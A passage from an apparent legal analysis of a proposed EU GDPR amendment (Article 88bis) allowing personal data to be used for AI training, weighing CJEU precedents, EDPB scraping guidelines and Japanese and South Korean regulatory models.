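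The closest precedent concerns registers of company owners. A 2015 directive against money laundering gave access to people who could show a legitimate interest. A 2018 amendment opened the registers to everyone, partly because "legitimate interest" had proved hard to define. In *WM and Sovim* (2022), the CJEU accepted the amendment's aim but struck it down, holding that this difficulty did not justify giving everyone access. *The interplay between corporate transparency and personal data protection* (Allioui, 2026) connects that judgment to *Jautiva*, a September 2026 ruling on public access to shareholders' details.

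Critics of Article 88bis could argue that the legislature is avoiding a difficult case-by-case test by giving everyone permission, as it did in the registers case. The comparison holds only on noyb's reading of the clause. If the balancing test survives, the legislature has kept what it abandoned in that case.

Defenders would also point out that the registers law forced companies to publish people's details, whereas Article 88bis would not require anyone to do anything. That difference is real but probably not decisive, because a law that removes a person's protection against a company also changes their legal position. Spain's Constitutional Court struck down a permission for political parties because the legislature had left out the safeguards.

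At the necessity step, critics would have an unusually good argument, because the Commission itself proposed a milder law with an unconditional right to object. That right would interfere less, and experiments on opt-outs suggest that developers would lose little by it. The Council would have to explain why it preferred the harsher version. The way the law was prepared could also count against it. In 2010 the CJEU struck down rules on publishing the names of farmers who received EU subsidies, because the institutions had not properly considered less intrusive ways of informing the public. noyb complains that the Commission prepared this proposal without assessing its effect on fundamental rights.

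Winning a case that reaches the CJEU might not help people whose data developers had already used, because developers could have released and replaced several generations of models before the court ruled.

### What a legislature could settle

Leaving the balance to judges has had drawbacks over the last two years. The Cologne and Schleswig rulings still contradict each other, and what the Cologne court examined depended on what a consumer association happened to plead. But judges have the advantage of hearing about a particular developer and its actual safeguards, which a legislature cannot know in advance.

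Regulators have produced the most detailed rules. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, from July 2026, told private developers to consider synthetic data before collecting anything, to define what they collect, and to skip sites that clearly oppose scraping or that by their nature contain certain types of data. Developers may not have to notify people individually if that would take disproportionate effort. The guidelines interpret the GDPR but do not bind courts, and Barczentewicz's complaint that regulators are deciding what legislators should decide is somewhat persuasive, even for people who like the result.

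A legislature is best placed to set the limits that should apply whether or not anyone complains: which kinds of source developers must leave out, how well their filters must work, and when they must delete the corpus. Judges could then weigh the remaining questions. Article 88bis, as Cornelißen describes it, sets some of these limits for sensitive data and almost none for other personal data. It also settles which legal basis a developer may use, but the EDPB and the Cologne court had already largely accepted that basis.

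Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission published a reform plan in January 2026 that would let companies pass personal data to others, and collect sensitive data that are already public, without consent if the data are used only to produce statistics. AI development would count as producing statistics where it can fairly be described that way. Provider and recipient would have to publish what they were doing and agree in writing, and the recipient could not use the data for anything else. These details may have changed. The plan builds on the argument, made by defenders of pretraining in Europe, that training is a statistical use, but it makes the limit on later use a condition of the permission. A general model that could repeat a person's details would be hard to reconcile with that condition.

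South Korea lets developers rely on legitimate interest for public data, under guidance from its data protection commission, but its statute requires that the interest *clearly* outweigh the person's rights. Bills introduced in the National Assembly in 2025 would also have let companies reuse personal data they already held to develop AI, provided that anonymised or pseudonymised data would not suffice, the risk to people was very low, and the commission had examined and approved the plan.

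This comes closest to what Taiwan's justices wanted from a supervisor, and it puts the weighing before training, when a refusal can still keep the data out. It also delays projects, and a regulator that must approve each one needs staff who can understand it. For the social network in example (b), the commission could make approval conditional on filtering out posts about other people's health, without the brother having to know about the application.
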